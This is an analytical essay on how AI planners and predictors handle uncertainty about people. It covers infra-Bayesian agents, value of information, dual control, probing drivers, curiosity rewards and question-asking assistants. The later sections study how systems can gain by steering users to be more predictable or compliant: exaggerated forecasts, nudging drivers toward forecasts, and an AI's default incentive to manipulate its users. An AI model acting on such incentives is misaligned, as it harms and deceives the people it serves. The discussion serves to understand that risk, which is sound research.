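*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Aryal and colleagues, describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems with no lasting state. With a single a-measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems, as the theory predicts.

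In a second test, the agent chose between two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step. The chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Its worst case was better than that of the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but those agents started out certain that each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing that arm however often the first did better, because it doesn't use past results to predict the next step.

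A third test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and fills a closed box accordingly before the agent chooses. A visible box holds 1, and the closed box holds 10 only if the predictor expected the agent to take the closed box alone. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, taking only the closed box yields $10\alpha$ on average, and taking both yields $10(1-\alpha)+1$. Taking only the closed box is therefore better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

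In the theory, an agent can also handle an accurate predictor without such a description. It allows for any prediction but assumes that a wrong one would lead to infinite reward, so the predictor is always right in the agent's worst case. Kosoy and Appel found that this method fails for some problems where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

The last test shows the advantages and disadvantages most clearly. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that was either accurate or badly wrong. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always chose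 the arm with the higher expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

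When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent, because it kept avoiding a danger that was rarely present. The regret figures imply that each choice of the trapped arm lost about 9.6 on average, while choosing the better arm in a safe world gained only 0.4. A Bayesian that knew which arm paid more often would therefore avoid that arm if the chance of a risky world was above 4%. The experiment shows the harm from a prior that is wrong by a factor of about a hundred, but a moderately cautious prior would have prevented most of that harm.

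### Guarantees without a model of the person

A planner can also work without hypotheses about the person and judge its results against the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the person would have accepted the bold plan on 700 of 1,000 days, always proposing it would have yielded 7,000, and the planner's regret is its shortfall from that total. Standard algorithms such as Exp3 choose at random, favouring plans that have done well. With a fixed number of plans, their expected regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of days, even if an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses the responses, as long as the adversary doesn't know the next random choice in advance.

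For an assistant with two plans, this is a better guarantee than the maximin one. The best fixed plan in hindsight earns at least as much on average as the best plan under worst-case assumptions, so a learner that matches the first in the long run does at least as well as the second. If acceptance stays at 0.7, a maximin planner that knows only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.9 earns 5 a day, while the hindsight learner approaches 7. Kosoy and Pathak note that robust bandits with finitely many plans reduce to this older problem. Credal sets are more useful when there are infinitely many plans and people's responses can change abruptly, as with the traffic lights, because trying a few plans then reveals little about the others.

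However, a fixed plan can be a poor standard of comparison. If a person alternates between accepting and declining, both fixed plans earn 5 a day, so a learner can have no regret and still miss the 7.5 a day available from following the pattern. Regret also doesn't account for how different earlier proposals would have changed the person's responses. For example, if a person accepts a bold plan only after it has been proposed on the two previous days, an assistant that always chooses the safe plan has no regret, because a single bold proposal would have failed on any given day. But it could earn close to 10 a day by proposing the bold plan every day.

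Conformal methods control how often a system makes errors, and their adaptive versions do so without assuming anything about how the data arise. In the version Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, a system forecasts a set of possible outcomes, enlarging its future sets after each miss and shrinking them slightly after each success. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), by Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, applies the same kind of correction directly to decisions, including a robot's movements around people.

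A version for the assistant needs only a forecast $f_t$ from any predictor, good or bad, and a threshold $c_t$. The assistant proposes the bold plan when $f_t$ is at least $c_t$. After each day it adjusts the threshold:

$$c_{t+1} \;=\; c_t+\gamma\,(e_t-\varepsilon)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the person declined a bold plan that day and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is the target rate of refusals and $\gamma$ is the step size. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ days gives

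$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t \;=\; \varepsilon+\frac{c_{T+1}-c_1}{\gamma\,T}$$

The threshold cannot exceed $1+\gamma$, because a refusal can raise it only when it is no higher than the forecast, which is at most 1. With a target of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.5, the person can decline bold plans on at most about 11% of the first 1,000 days. This holds even if the person knows the rule and tries to defeat it.

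A low rate of refusals doesn't guarantee good plans. If the person accepts 60% of bold plans at random and the forecast is always 60%, the assistant can propose the bold plan on only a quarter of days before refusals reach 10% of days. It then earns 5.25 a day, while proposing the bold plan every day would earn 6. If the person declines everything, the assistant still tries the bold plan about one day in ten and earns 4.5 a day, less than the maximin planner's 5.

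For a robot near people, an error means someone moved outside the region the robot had forecast. Adaptive conformal methods keep the average rate of these errors near a target, but the errors may still cluster. A robot could meet a 5% target by being right in empty corridors and often wrong in crowds, where mistakes are most dangerous.

### Is worst-case planning too timid?

The main objection to maximin planning is that the worst case can be very different from what usually happens. The assistant considers only the bottom of the range, so it plays safe whether the probability of acceptance lies between 0.2 and 0.9 or between 0.49 and 1. The safe plan earns 5 however willing the person is, so the assistant never does better than its guarantee. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that a planner without a real adversary will do better than its guarantee, which is often true but not in this case.

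A stronger reply is that an infra-Bayesian planner can give probabilities to its hypotheses and assume the worst case only within each one, as Kosoy explained to Filan. Suppose the assistant gives 90% to the hypothesis that the person accepts at least 70% of bold plans, and 10% to the hypothesis that they might do anything. The bold plan is worth 7 in the worst case under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, so its overall value is $0.9\times 7+0.1\times 0=6.3$, and the assistant proposes it. The planner's caution therefore depends on how its designer divides uncertainty between probabilities and open ranges. The designer still needs a probability for each hypothesis, but not for every detail of the person's behaviour.

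The planner can also keep the range and change the rule. If the range is 0.2 to 0.9, the safe plan can fall short of the better plan by as much as 4 a day, and the bold plan by at most 3. A planner that minimizes its largest possible shortfall would therefore choose the bold plan if it had to pick one, even though it uses the same range as the maximin planner. So the choice also depends on whether the designer judges the worst case by the lowest payoff or by the largest shortfall.

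Another objection is that even partial hypotheses about a person may need so much detail to be useful that no real system could hold them, which was the original problem with complete models. A partial hypothesis helps only if it is true and strong enough to support a useful guarantee. "The person accepts 90% of bold plans on even days" is false if they fall ill for a month. Adding "unless they are ill" means modelling illness, and holidays and family emergencies would need exceptions too. Weakening the rule to "at least 10%" might make it true, but then the assistant would always choose the safe plan.

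Defenders reply that a true description of the person probably implies a simpler statement that a system can represent. The learner's hypothesis class needs to include only that statement, even though the full description may lie outside every class the learner could use. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes the goal as a learning theory in which a fairly limited class of hypotheses is enough to rule out very stupid behaviour in any environment. Whether such classes exist for human behaviour is an open question. The theorems assume that a suitable class is available, and the experiments so far used hypotheses that the researchers had matched to the problem.

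The assistant could search its own records for simple rules that hold, but only if those records include the person's answers. If its only hypothesis is the range from 0.2 to 0.9, it never proposes the bold plan, so it never sees an answer that could justify a narrower range.

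## When a planner gains by probing a person

An assistant that has always proposed safe plans could propose a bold one to learn how the person responds, but it would risk wasting a day. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how the assistant could use what it learns.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a new user is equally likely to be willing or reluctant. Willing users accept 90% of bold plans and reluctant users accept 20%. An assistant that doesn't know the user's type expects 55% acceptance, so it proposes the bold plan and earns an average of 5.5 a day. If it knew the type, it would earn 9 from willing users with the bold plan and 5 from reluctant users with the safe one, or 7 on average. Knowing the type is therefore worth 1.5 a day. If every user instead accepts bold plans on a random 55% of days, the bold plan still earns 5.5, but probing gains nothing because there is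 no type to discover.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. For a fact $X$ that the planner could learn before choosing a plan $a$ with payoff $r$, it is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r\mid a,x]\Bigr]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[r\mid a]$$

The first term is the average payoff when the planner learns $X$ and then chooses, and the second is its payoff when it chooses now. The difference can't be negative, because the planner can always ignore what it learns, but it can be zero. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that recommends how many calories to eat, based on a step counter. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count is worth nothing to this system, because it adds no information beyond the count.

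A single response gives only partial information about the user's type. The forecast of 55% has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and the responses of a user of known type have an average entropy of 0.60 bits, so one response carries about 0.40 bits about the type. If the user accepts, the forecast for the next day rises to 77%. If the user declines, it falls to 28% and the assistant switches to the safe plan. Averaged over both responses, the assistant's payoff on the next day is 6.5, so one response adds 1 to the payoff, compared with 1.5 for full knowledge of the type. A response from the user who accepts at random carries no information about anything lasting.

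A response can carry information about a user without being useful to the assistant. If willing users accept 90% of bold plans and reluctant ones accept 60%, a response carries 0.09 bits about which type the user is. But the bold plan is better for both types, so the response would not change what the assistant does.

In these examples the assistant sacrifices nothing to learn about the user, because the bold plan is already its best choice. Now suppose only 30% of new users are willing, with the original acceptance rates of 90% and 20%. The forecast chance of acceptance is 41%, and proposing the bold plan has an expected payoff 0.9 lower than playing safe. An acceptance would raise the forecast to 66%, enough to make the bold plan worthwhile the next day, and knowing the user's response adds an average of 0.66 to the payoff for each later day. The assistant should therefore play safe if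 only one day remains after the probe, but propose the bold plan if two or more remain, even though it expects the user to decline.

A planner that cares only about reward probes a person when three conditions hold: more observations can reduce its uncertainty, what it learns could change a decision, and the improvement would add more reward than the probe gives up. If an assistant has a thousand users of the same unknown type, or one user for a thousand days, even a probe that gives up a lot of reward can meet the last condition.

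### Dual control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum analysed this trade-off in 1960, for machines controlling a process they do not fully understand. He called it dual control, because each action affects both the process and what the controller knows about it. The optimal policy follows from a recursion over beliefs. If $b$ is the assistant's belief about the user and $n$ is the number of days left, then

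$$V_n(b) \;=\; \max_a\Bigl\{\, r(b,a)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{n-1}(b')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is today's expected payoff and $b'$ is the belief after today's response. The formula contains no separate reward for learning, so information is valuable only because a better belief leads to better choices later.

For the user who is willing with probability 30%, starting with the bold plan is worth 9.76 when two days are left, and playing safe on both days is worth 10. With three days left, the bold start is worth 15.65 and playing safe throughout is worth 15. The advantage is a little larger than the simple estimate of 0.66 a day suggests, because a second bold proposal also produces information.

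The calculation is far too large for realistic problems because the number of possible future beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. A common shortcut is to act on the current belief as if nothing more could be learned, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose the assistant starts out treating both types as equally likely. A willing user declines the first bold plan 10% of the time. When that happens, the forecast drops to 28%, the assistant switches to the safe plan, and it never gets another response that could correct the mistake. It loses 4 a day from then on. Control engineers call a similar failure "turn-off", in which a cautious controller acts so little that it stops learning. Wittenmark's encyclopedia entry on dual control describes a common repair, which is to start with a cautious controller and add a term to its objective that rewards better estimates.

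### Cars that test other drivers

An early experiment with people used this kind of added term. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated car to find out whether another driver was paying attention. At each step the car received the reward

$$H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

Together, the first two terms give the reduction in the entropy of the car's belief about the driver. The last term covers the car's ordinary driving goals, including avoiding collisions, and the designers chose the weight $\lambda$ by experiment. The car predicted how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would react to its manoeuvres, and looked for ones that would make their reactions differ. It edged into the other driver's lane, braked in front of them, or crept into an intersection.

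Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car identified their state significantly better than a car that only watched. When the driver was distracted, the car pulled back, for example by returning to its own lane. Sadigh and colleagues did not claim that probing made the car better at reaching its destination, and they did not test whether people would accept being probed.

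A fixed reward for information can make a car learn things it doesn't need to know. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, removed that reward and approximated Feldbaum's recursion directly, using a tree of possible reactions. Under the exact recursion, a robot probes people only as far as probing improves its expected performance. In one simulated trial, their car overtook a human-driven car in six seconds. A planner that learned only passively was still behind after ten seconds because it had not discovered that the driver would make room.

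Hu and Fisac ran 100 simulated trials for each setting of each planner. Their planner consistently drove better than one with an added information reward. Its collision rate stayed below 15%, which was lower than the alternatives' rates but still far too high for a road. The calculation also took about 0.48 seconds for each 0.2-second step with one other driver, and about 4 seconds with two other drivers and a pedestrian.

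Recent planners follow the same idea. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a motorway ramp accelerates 0.8 seconds into the simulation to see whether the driver beside it will yield. This sacrifices some short-term performance but gives the car a clearer idea of the other driver's intentions before it merges. The planner in *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) also adjusts its safety margin to how certain it is about the other driver. In one simulated episode, it was the only planner tested that merged ahead of a cooperative driver, and it finished in 5.4 seconds.

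Most of these planners treat the driver's character as fixed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) names this assumption as a limitation, and Sadigh and colleagues warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), by contrast, the car's manoeuvres both reveal the other driver's intentions and push the driver towards yielding. If the driver then yields, a planner that assumes a fixed character will conclude that the driver was cooperative all along.

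### Systems rewarded for learning

Some systems receive a reward simply for learning. Developers use such rewards when the real goal is so distant that an agent would rarely reach it by chance, as in a large maze. The simplest version rewards the agent for prediction errors, so it seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. Once the agent can fully predict what it will see in a corridor, it gets no more reward there and moves on.

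The method fails if the maze contains a television showing random noise. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the agent standing still in front of the screen and making no further progress. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy TV" problem by adding a television to a simulated maze, along with an action for changing the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently once the experiment had run long enough.

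A person who answers at random can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant's reward is its log loss, and it can choose which of three users to work with. Once it knows their acceptance rates, its average reward is 0.47 bits a day with a willing user, 0.72 with a reluctant one, and 0.99 with one who accepts on a random 55% of days. The assistant will stay with the random user, even though it has nothing left to learn about them.

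Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, described the problem and a remedy in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). His remedy was to reward reductions in error rather than error itself. Noise never becomes easier to predict, so it brings no reward. The 2021 paper instead estimates how much of the error is irreducible noise and discounts that part. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding learning progress, partly because experiments suggest that people monitor their own progress when they explore. It still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

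Information gain is another remedy, and theorists have studied it in an idealised form. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter developed knowledge-seeking agents, which have no goal except to learn about their environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two designs. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the log loss it expects on its observations. An information-seeking agent maximises how much its beliefs about the environment are expected to change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old beliefs from the new ones:

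$$\sum_\nu w'(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}$$

Here $w(\nu)$ and $w'(\nu)$ are the weights on a possible environment $\nu$ before and after an observation. The two designs behave identically if every environment the agent considers is deterministic, because any surprise then rules some of them out. With noise, the entropy-seeking agent keeps watching the television, while the information-seeking agent stops once further pictures no longer help it distinguish between environments. If a user is equally likely to be willing or reluctant, the expected total information gain over any number of days is at most 1 bit.

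*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that information-seeking agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation, since they only explore. This is a drawback for the user, because such an assistant would keep testing whether they accept 90% or 60% of bold plans, even though the answer would never change which plan is best. It would also give no weight to the user's time or patience unless its designer added a penalty for using them up.

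### Assistants that choose questions

Language models can probe people simply by asking. The expected information gain of a question $x$ about some unknown fact $\theta$, such as a user's taste in films, is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \;=\; H\bigl[p(y\mid x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H\bigl[p(y\mid\theta,x)\bigr]$$

This is the reducible part of the uncertainty about the answer $y$, which is the total minus the noise. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the person's identity is known, so the question is worth 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" starts at 0.89 bits and still has 0.88 once the identity is known, so the question is worth only about 0.01 bits. Like the noisy television, it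 is hard to predict but gives almost no useful information.

Their method has a language model list possible answers to the game, discards any that conflict with earlier replies, and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions, and the system asks the one with the highest estimated information gain. They tested it on 20 Questions with 100 targets in each of three categories. Across six language models, the success rate rose by an average of 37 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask informative questions. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show what each part contributed:

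| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction to ask informative questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Question with the most uncertain answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Question with the highest information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Highest information gain, without discarding conflicting guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The method also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users after up to five questions, but by a smaller amount. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer did no better there than the simple instruction. Tastes are less clear-cut than facts about animals, so more of the uncertainty in an answer is noise.

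In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much asking helps an assistant that already knows what people generally want. Their system first learns which preferences tend to go together, such as a liking for detail and for worked examples. It then asks each new user five questions, chosen by information gain or by how uncertain the answer is, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. They scored the resulting answers to medical, mathematical and other problems on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The system averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. On the mathematics problems, that model asked every user the same questions.

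The value of probing is better judged against a system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences. That system scored about 75.5, better than the trained model and only 5 points behind the system with five questions. Choosing the questions well also made little difference. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between the average-preference score and the score with full knowledge, and five random ones closed 21%. Most of the benefit came from what the system had already learned about other people.

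*When to Ask a Question* (2026) helps explain why with a simple model in which an assistant has $n$ yes-or-no preferences to satisfy. If it asks about $k$ of them and guesses $B$ of the rest wrongly, the user's utility is $n-k-B$, so each question lowers utility by 1, as does each wrong guess. If a preference is unrelated to the others, the assistant can guess it correctly at least half the time. Asking about it then prevents at most half a wrong guess on average, which doesn't make up for the 1 lost by asking. Asking raises expected utility only if the answer also improves guesses about other preferences.

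Information gain ignores these costs. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the value of information directly. Their assistant imagines several things the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how good its eventual response would be. It asks only if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{value of acting after the answer}\bigr]-\text{cost of asking and answering}\;>\;\text{value of acting now}$$

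In simulated household tasks, the assistant had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, choosing what to ask by information gain gave nearly as many correct answers as the assistant's method but needed more questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, the assistant asked less, because answering had become an easy way to learn what they meant.

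Language models played the users in all three experiments. Real users may answer carelessly, change their minds or become irritated by a fifth question. The argument that information can't have negative value holds only if asking changes nothing except what the assistant knows, so irritation undermines it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant looks only one question ahead, so it may also skip a question that is useful only when combined with another.

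### Probing with a wrong model

A planner calculates the value of a probe from its own model of the person, so an error in the model also distorts its decisions about what to learn. An overconfident planner stops probing too early. Suppose the assistant treats each day's answer as independent, but one mood determines all of a user's answers for a week. During a bad week, the user declines five bold plans. The assistant counts five pieces of evidence and concludes that the odds against a willing user are 32,768 to 1. Because one mood produced all five refusals, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the correct odds are 8 to 1. At those odds, knowing the user's type would still be worth 0.44 a day, but the assistant values it at about 0.0001 and never proposes a bold plan again.

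Language models have a similar weakness. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often became confident too soon and proposed answers that conflicted with earlier replies. Without the step that discarded such answers, the calculated information gains were so misleading that the system did worse on animals and things than with no calculation at all. More time to reason doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models given more time generally asked fewer questions, apparently because they spent it composing an answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request.

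A planner can also make the opposite error and treat random behavior as something it could learn to predict. Suppose a user accepts a random 45% of bold plans, but the assistant considers only exact rules, such as "accepts on Mondays and after holidays". It calculates that finding the rule would let it earn 7.25 a day instead of 5, so it keeps proposing the bold plan to test possible rules, which earns 0.5 a day less on average. Each answer eliminates some rules, but there are always others that fit every answer so far and give different predictions for tomorrow, so the assistant keeps probing forever without learning anything useful.

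Curiosity rewards have the same problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that a poor learning algorithm or too narrow a class of models has the same effect as true randomness. For example, an agent that considers only fixed acceptance rates never discovers the pattern in the person who accepts every second bold plan. If it is rewarded for prediction errors, it earns about 1 bit a day from this perfectly regular person forever. If it is rewarded for learning progress or information gain, it soon loses its incentive to probe the person, because its predictions stop improving.

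### Predictors trained on fixed records

Probing requires an action that changes what the learner observes. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset has no such action, because its forecasts during training don't affect which records it sees next. If the records cover only weekdays, the predictor can't collect weekend data, however useful that data would be.

A planner that cannot question anyone during training can still learn to imitate people who probe. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model on records of experts' conversations, including medical ones. The method identifies what the expert went on to find out in each conversation and trains the model to seek the same information. The paper presents this as a practical substitute for calculating information gain, which is intractable in open-ended conversations. Once deployed, the model asks real people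 questions, but it may inherit gaps in the records. A doctor who can see that a patient is limping doesn't need to ask about it, so a model trained on the transcript may not ask either.

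## When a system gains by making a person easier to predict

A predictor trained on fixed records cannot question or change the people in them. But once people react to a system's forecasts or proposals, the system may score better by changing how they respond. How much it can gain depends on how its designer scores it and how long the change lasts.

### What a predictor saves

Suppose a person accepts the bold plan on a random half of days. Even the assistant's best forecast would have an average log loss of 1 bit a day. If nightly reminders turned acceptance into a habit that held on 90% of days, the best forecast would average only 0.47 bits. Suppose also that poor forecasts while the habit forms add 5 bits of loss in total. The habit lowers the loss by 0.53 bits a day, so it offsets those 5 bits within ten days. After a year, the assistant's total loss is about 189 bits lower than it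 would have been without the habit. A habit of declining on 90% of days would lower the loss just as much, because log loss doesn't depend on which answer the person gives.

A myopic learner, which optimises only the present step, would not send the reminders, because they raise today's loss and lower only later losses. But if today's forecast influences today's answer, even a myopic learner can lower its loss by influencing that answer.

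### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define a score that includes this influence. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results when people respond to that model. The performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]$$

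The parameters appear twice because the model determines the forecasts and also affects the behaviour it forecasts. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} \;\in\; \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]$$

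An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin shows how the two can differ. Suppose a person who hears no forecast accepts 70% of bold plans at weekends and 30% on weekdays. An announced forecast raises their acceptance rate by 1 percentage point for every 4 points it is above 50%, and lowers it by 1 point for every 4 it is below. If the assistant announces 70% for Saturday, the person accepts with probability 75%. With repeated retraining, the Saturday forecast settles at 76.7%, where it is correct and the average squared error is 0.179.

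An assistant that minimised performative risk would announce 90%. The person would then accept only 80% of the time, so the forecast would be wrong, but the average squared error would fall to 0.170. The exaggeration reduces the error because it makes the person more consistent. If the person instead reacted against forecasts with the same strength, the optimal forecast would be an understatement of 63%, and the person would accept 67% of the time.

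Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, separate the two ways to lower this risk. If $\phi$ is the model currently in use, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}[\ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}[\ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{steering}}$$

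The learning term is the new model's loss on people as they behave now. The steering term is the change in that loss once people respond to the new model. When the assistant moves from 76.7% to 90%, the learning term is 0.197, 0.018 higher than before, but the steering term lowers the loss by 0.027.

Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as given, so it works only on the learning term. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that without these conditions, a stable model can be far from optimal. Retraining may also miss the stable point if the system observes only some of the outcomes. Valdrighi,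 Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study this problem in systems that observe results only for the people they accept. The assistant also misses some outcomes on days when it proposes the safe plan.

The optimum is also harder to recognise than a stable point. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a designer can check for stability using data the current model produces, but to check for optimality would have to know how people would respond to every other model. A designer who only retrains is therefore unlikely to reach a steering optimum, while one who experiments with different models and keeps the best may find it.

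How much a company can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a company's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. The paper proves an upper limit on the gain from steering, and this limit falls as performative power falls. In its market model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power. Competition between two companies can reduce that power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes. One of the paper's examples is a video platform that rewards creators for consistency, which makes each video's audience easier to forecast.

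A company could also make its forecasts first and then push people towards them. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a platform that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers use its app while driving. The platform gives the insurer forecasts for a sample of drivers, then spends the next week adjusting their notifications to bring their app use closer to the forecasts. The forecasts look accurate, but drivers with high forecasts have become more dangerous, and the accuracy may not carry over to drivers the platform has not pushed. Shmueli and Tafti say platforms have the means and motive to do this, but give no evidence that any platform has done it.

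Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse a related danger for a system that learns from its own users. In the worst case, existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They prove that the more a system changes the world through its predictions, the less it can learn from the world.

### What a planner gains

A planner benefits from a more predictable person only if better forecasts improve its choices. Suppose an assistant earns 10 when the person accepts a bold plan, nothing when they decline it, and 5 from a safe plan. If the person accepts bold plans at random 55% of the time, the assistant proposes one every day and earns an average of 5.5. Now suppose the person changes so that they would accept on only half the days, but the assistant knows each morning whether they will. It proposes the bold plan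 on those days and the safe plan on the others, and earns an average of 7.5. The assistant gains 2 a day even though the person accepts less often.

With a forecast of $p$, the better plan is worth $\max(10p,\,5)$, so the planner's average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(10p,\;5)\bigr]$$

For a given average acceptance rate, spreading the daily forecasts further apart never lowers this value, and it raises the value if some forecasts cross 50%. If the forecasts varied only between 52% and 58%, the assistant would still propose the bold plan every day and gain nothing from them. The assistant would gain most if the person accepted everything, which would earn it 10 a day. A planner with these payoffs therefore has more to gain from compliance than from predictability alone.

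A maximin planner can gain when its range of possible acceptance rates narrows. With a range of 0.2 to 0.9, the best it can guarantee is 5 a day, by playing safe. If shaping narrows the range to 0.7 to 0.9, the bold plan guarantees 7. The guarantee here depends only on the lower end of the range. Narrowing the original range to 0.2 to 0.3 would remove most of the uncertainty but leave the guarantee at 5, and widening 0.7 to 0.9 into 0.7 to 1 would leave it at 7. The planner also has to judge shaping by its worst case, so it may avoid reminders that could make the person less willing.

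### Targets and variance

Modest goals can also create an incentive to make people more regular. Suppose the assistant proposes the bold plan on all 30 days of a month, and its designer wants the number of acceptances $v$ to be 15. The score is $-(v-15)^2$, and its average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-(v-15)^2\bigr] \;=\; -\mathrm{Var}(v)-\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\bigr)^2$$

If the person accepts at random half the time, the expected number is exactly 15, so the last term is zero. The variance is 7.5, so the average score is −7.5. If the person accepted exactly every second plan, the score would always be 0. Even a target that matches the person's usual behaviour therefore rewards the assistant for removing the chance variation around it. A more capable planner might also try to control anything that could disturb the count, such as invitations from the person's friends.

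The assistant could also reduce this penalty without shaping the person. After the fifteenth acceptance, it could propose the safe plan for the rest of the month. It would then never overshoot, and the average penalty would fall by half, to 3.75. The other half comes from months with too few acceptances, which it can't fix this way.

Whether a person's variability hurts the assistant depends on how its payoff changes with the number of acceptances. If each acceptance is worth 10, the assistant earns an average of 150 a month from either the random person or the regular one, so it gains nothing by removing the variation. If it instead earns a bonus only for 20 or more acceptances in a month, variation helps, because the random person reaches 20 in about 5% of months and the person who accepts every second plan never does.

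### How a system can find the gain

Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an advanced AI whose goals depend on its users will by default have an incentive to influence them. For example, an AI that has learned to follow instructions will forecast more success if its users give it easier ones. This argument applies to planners that model their own effect on people, which many planners don't do.

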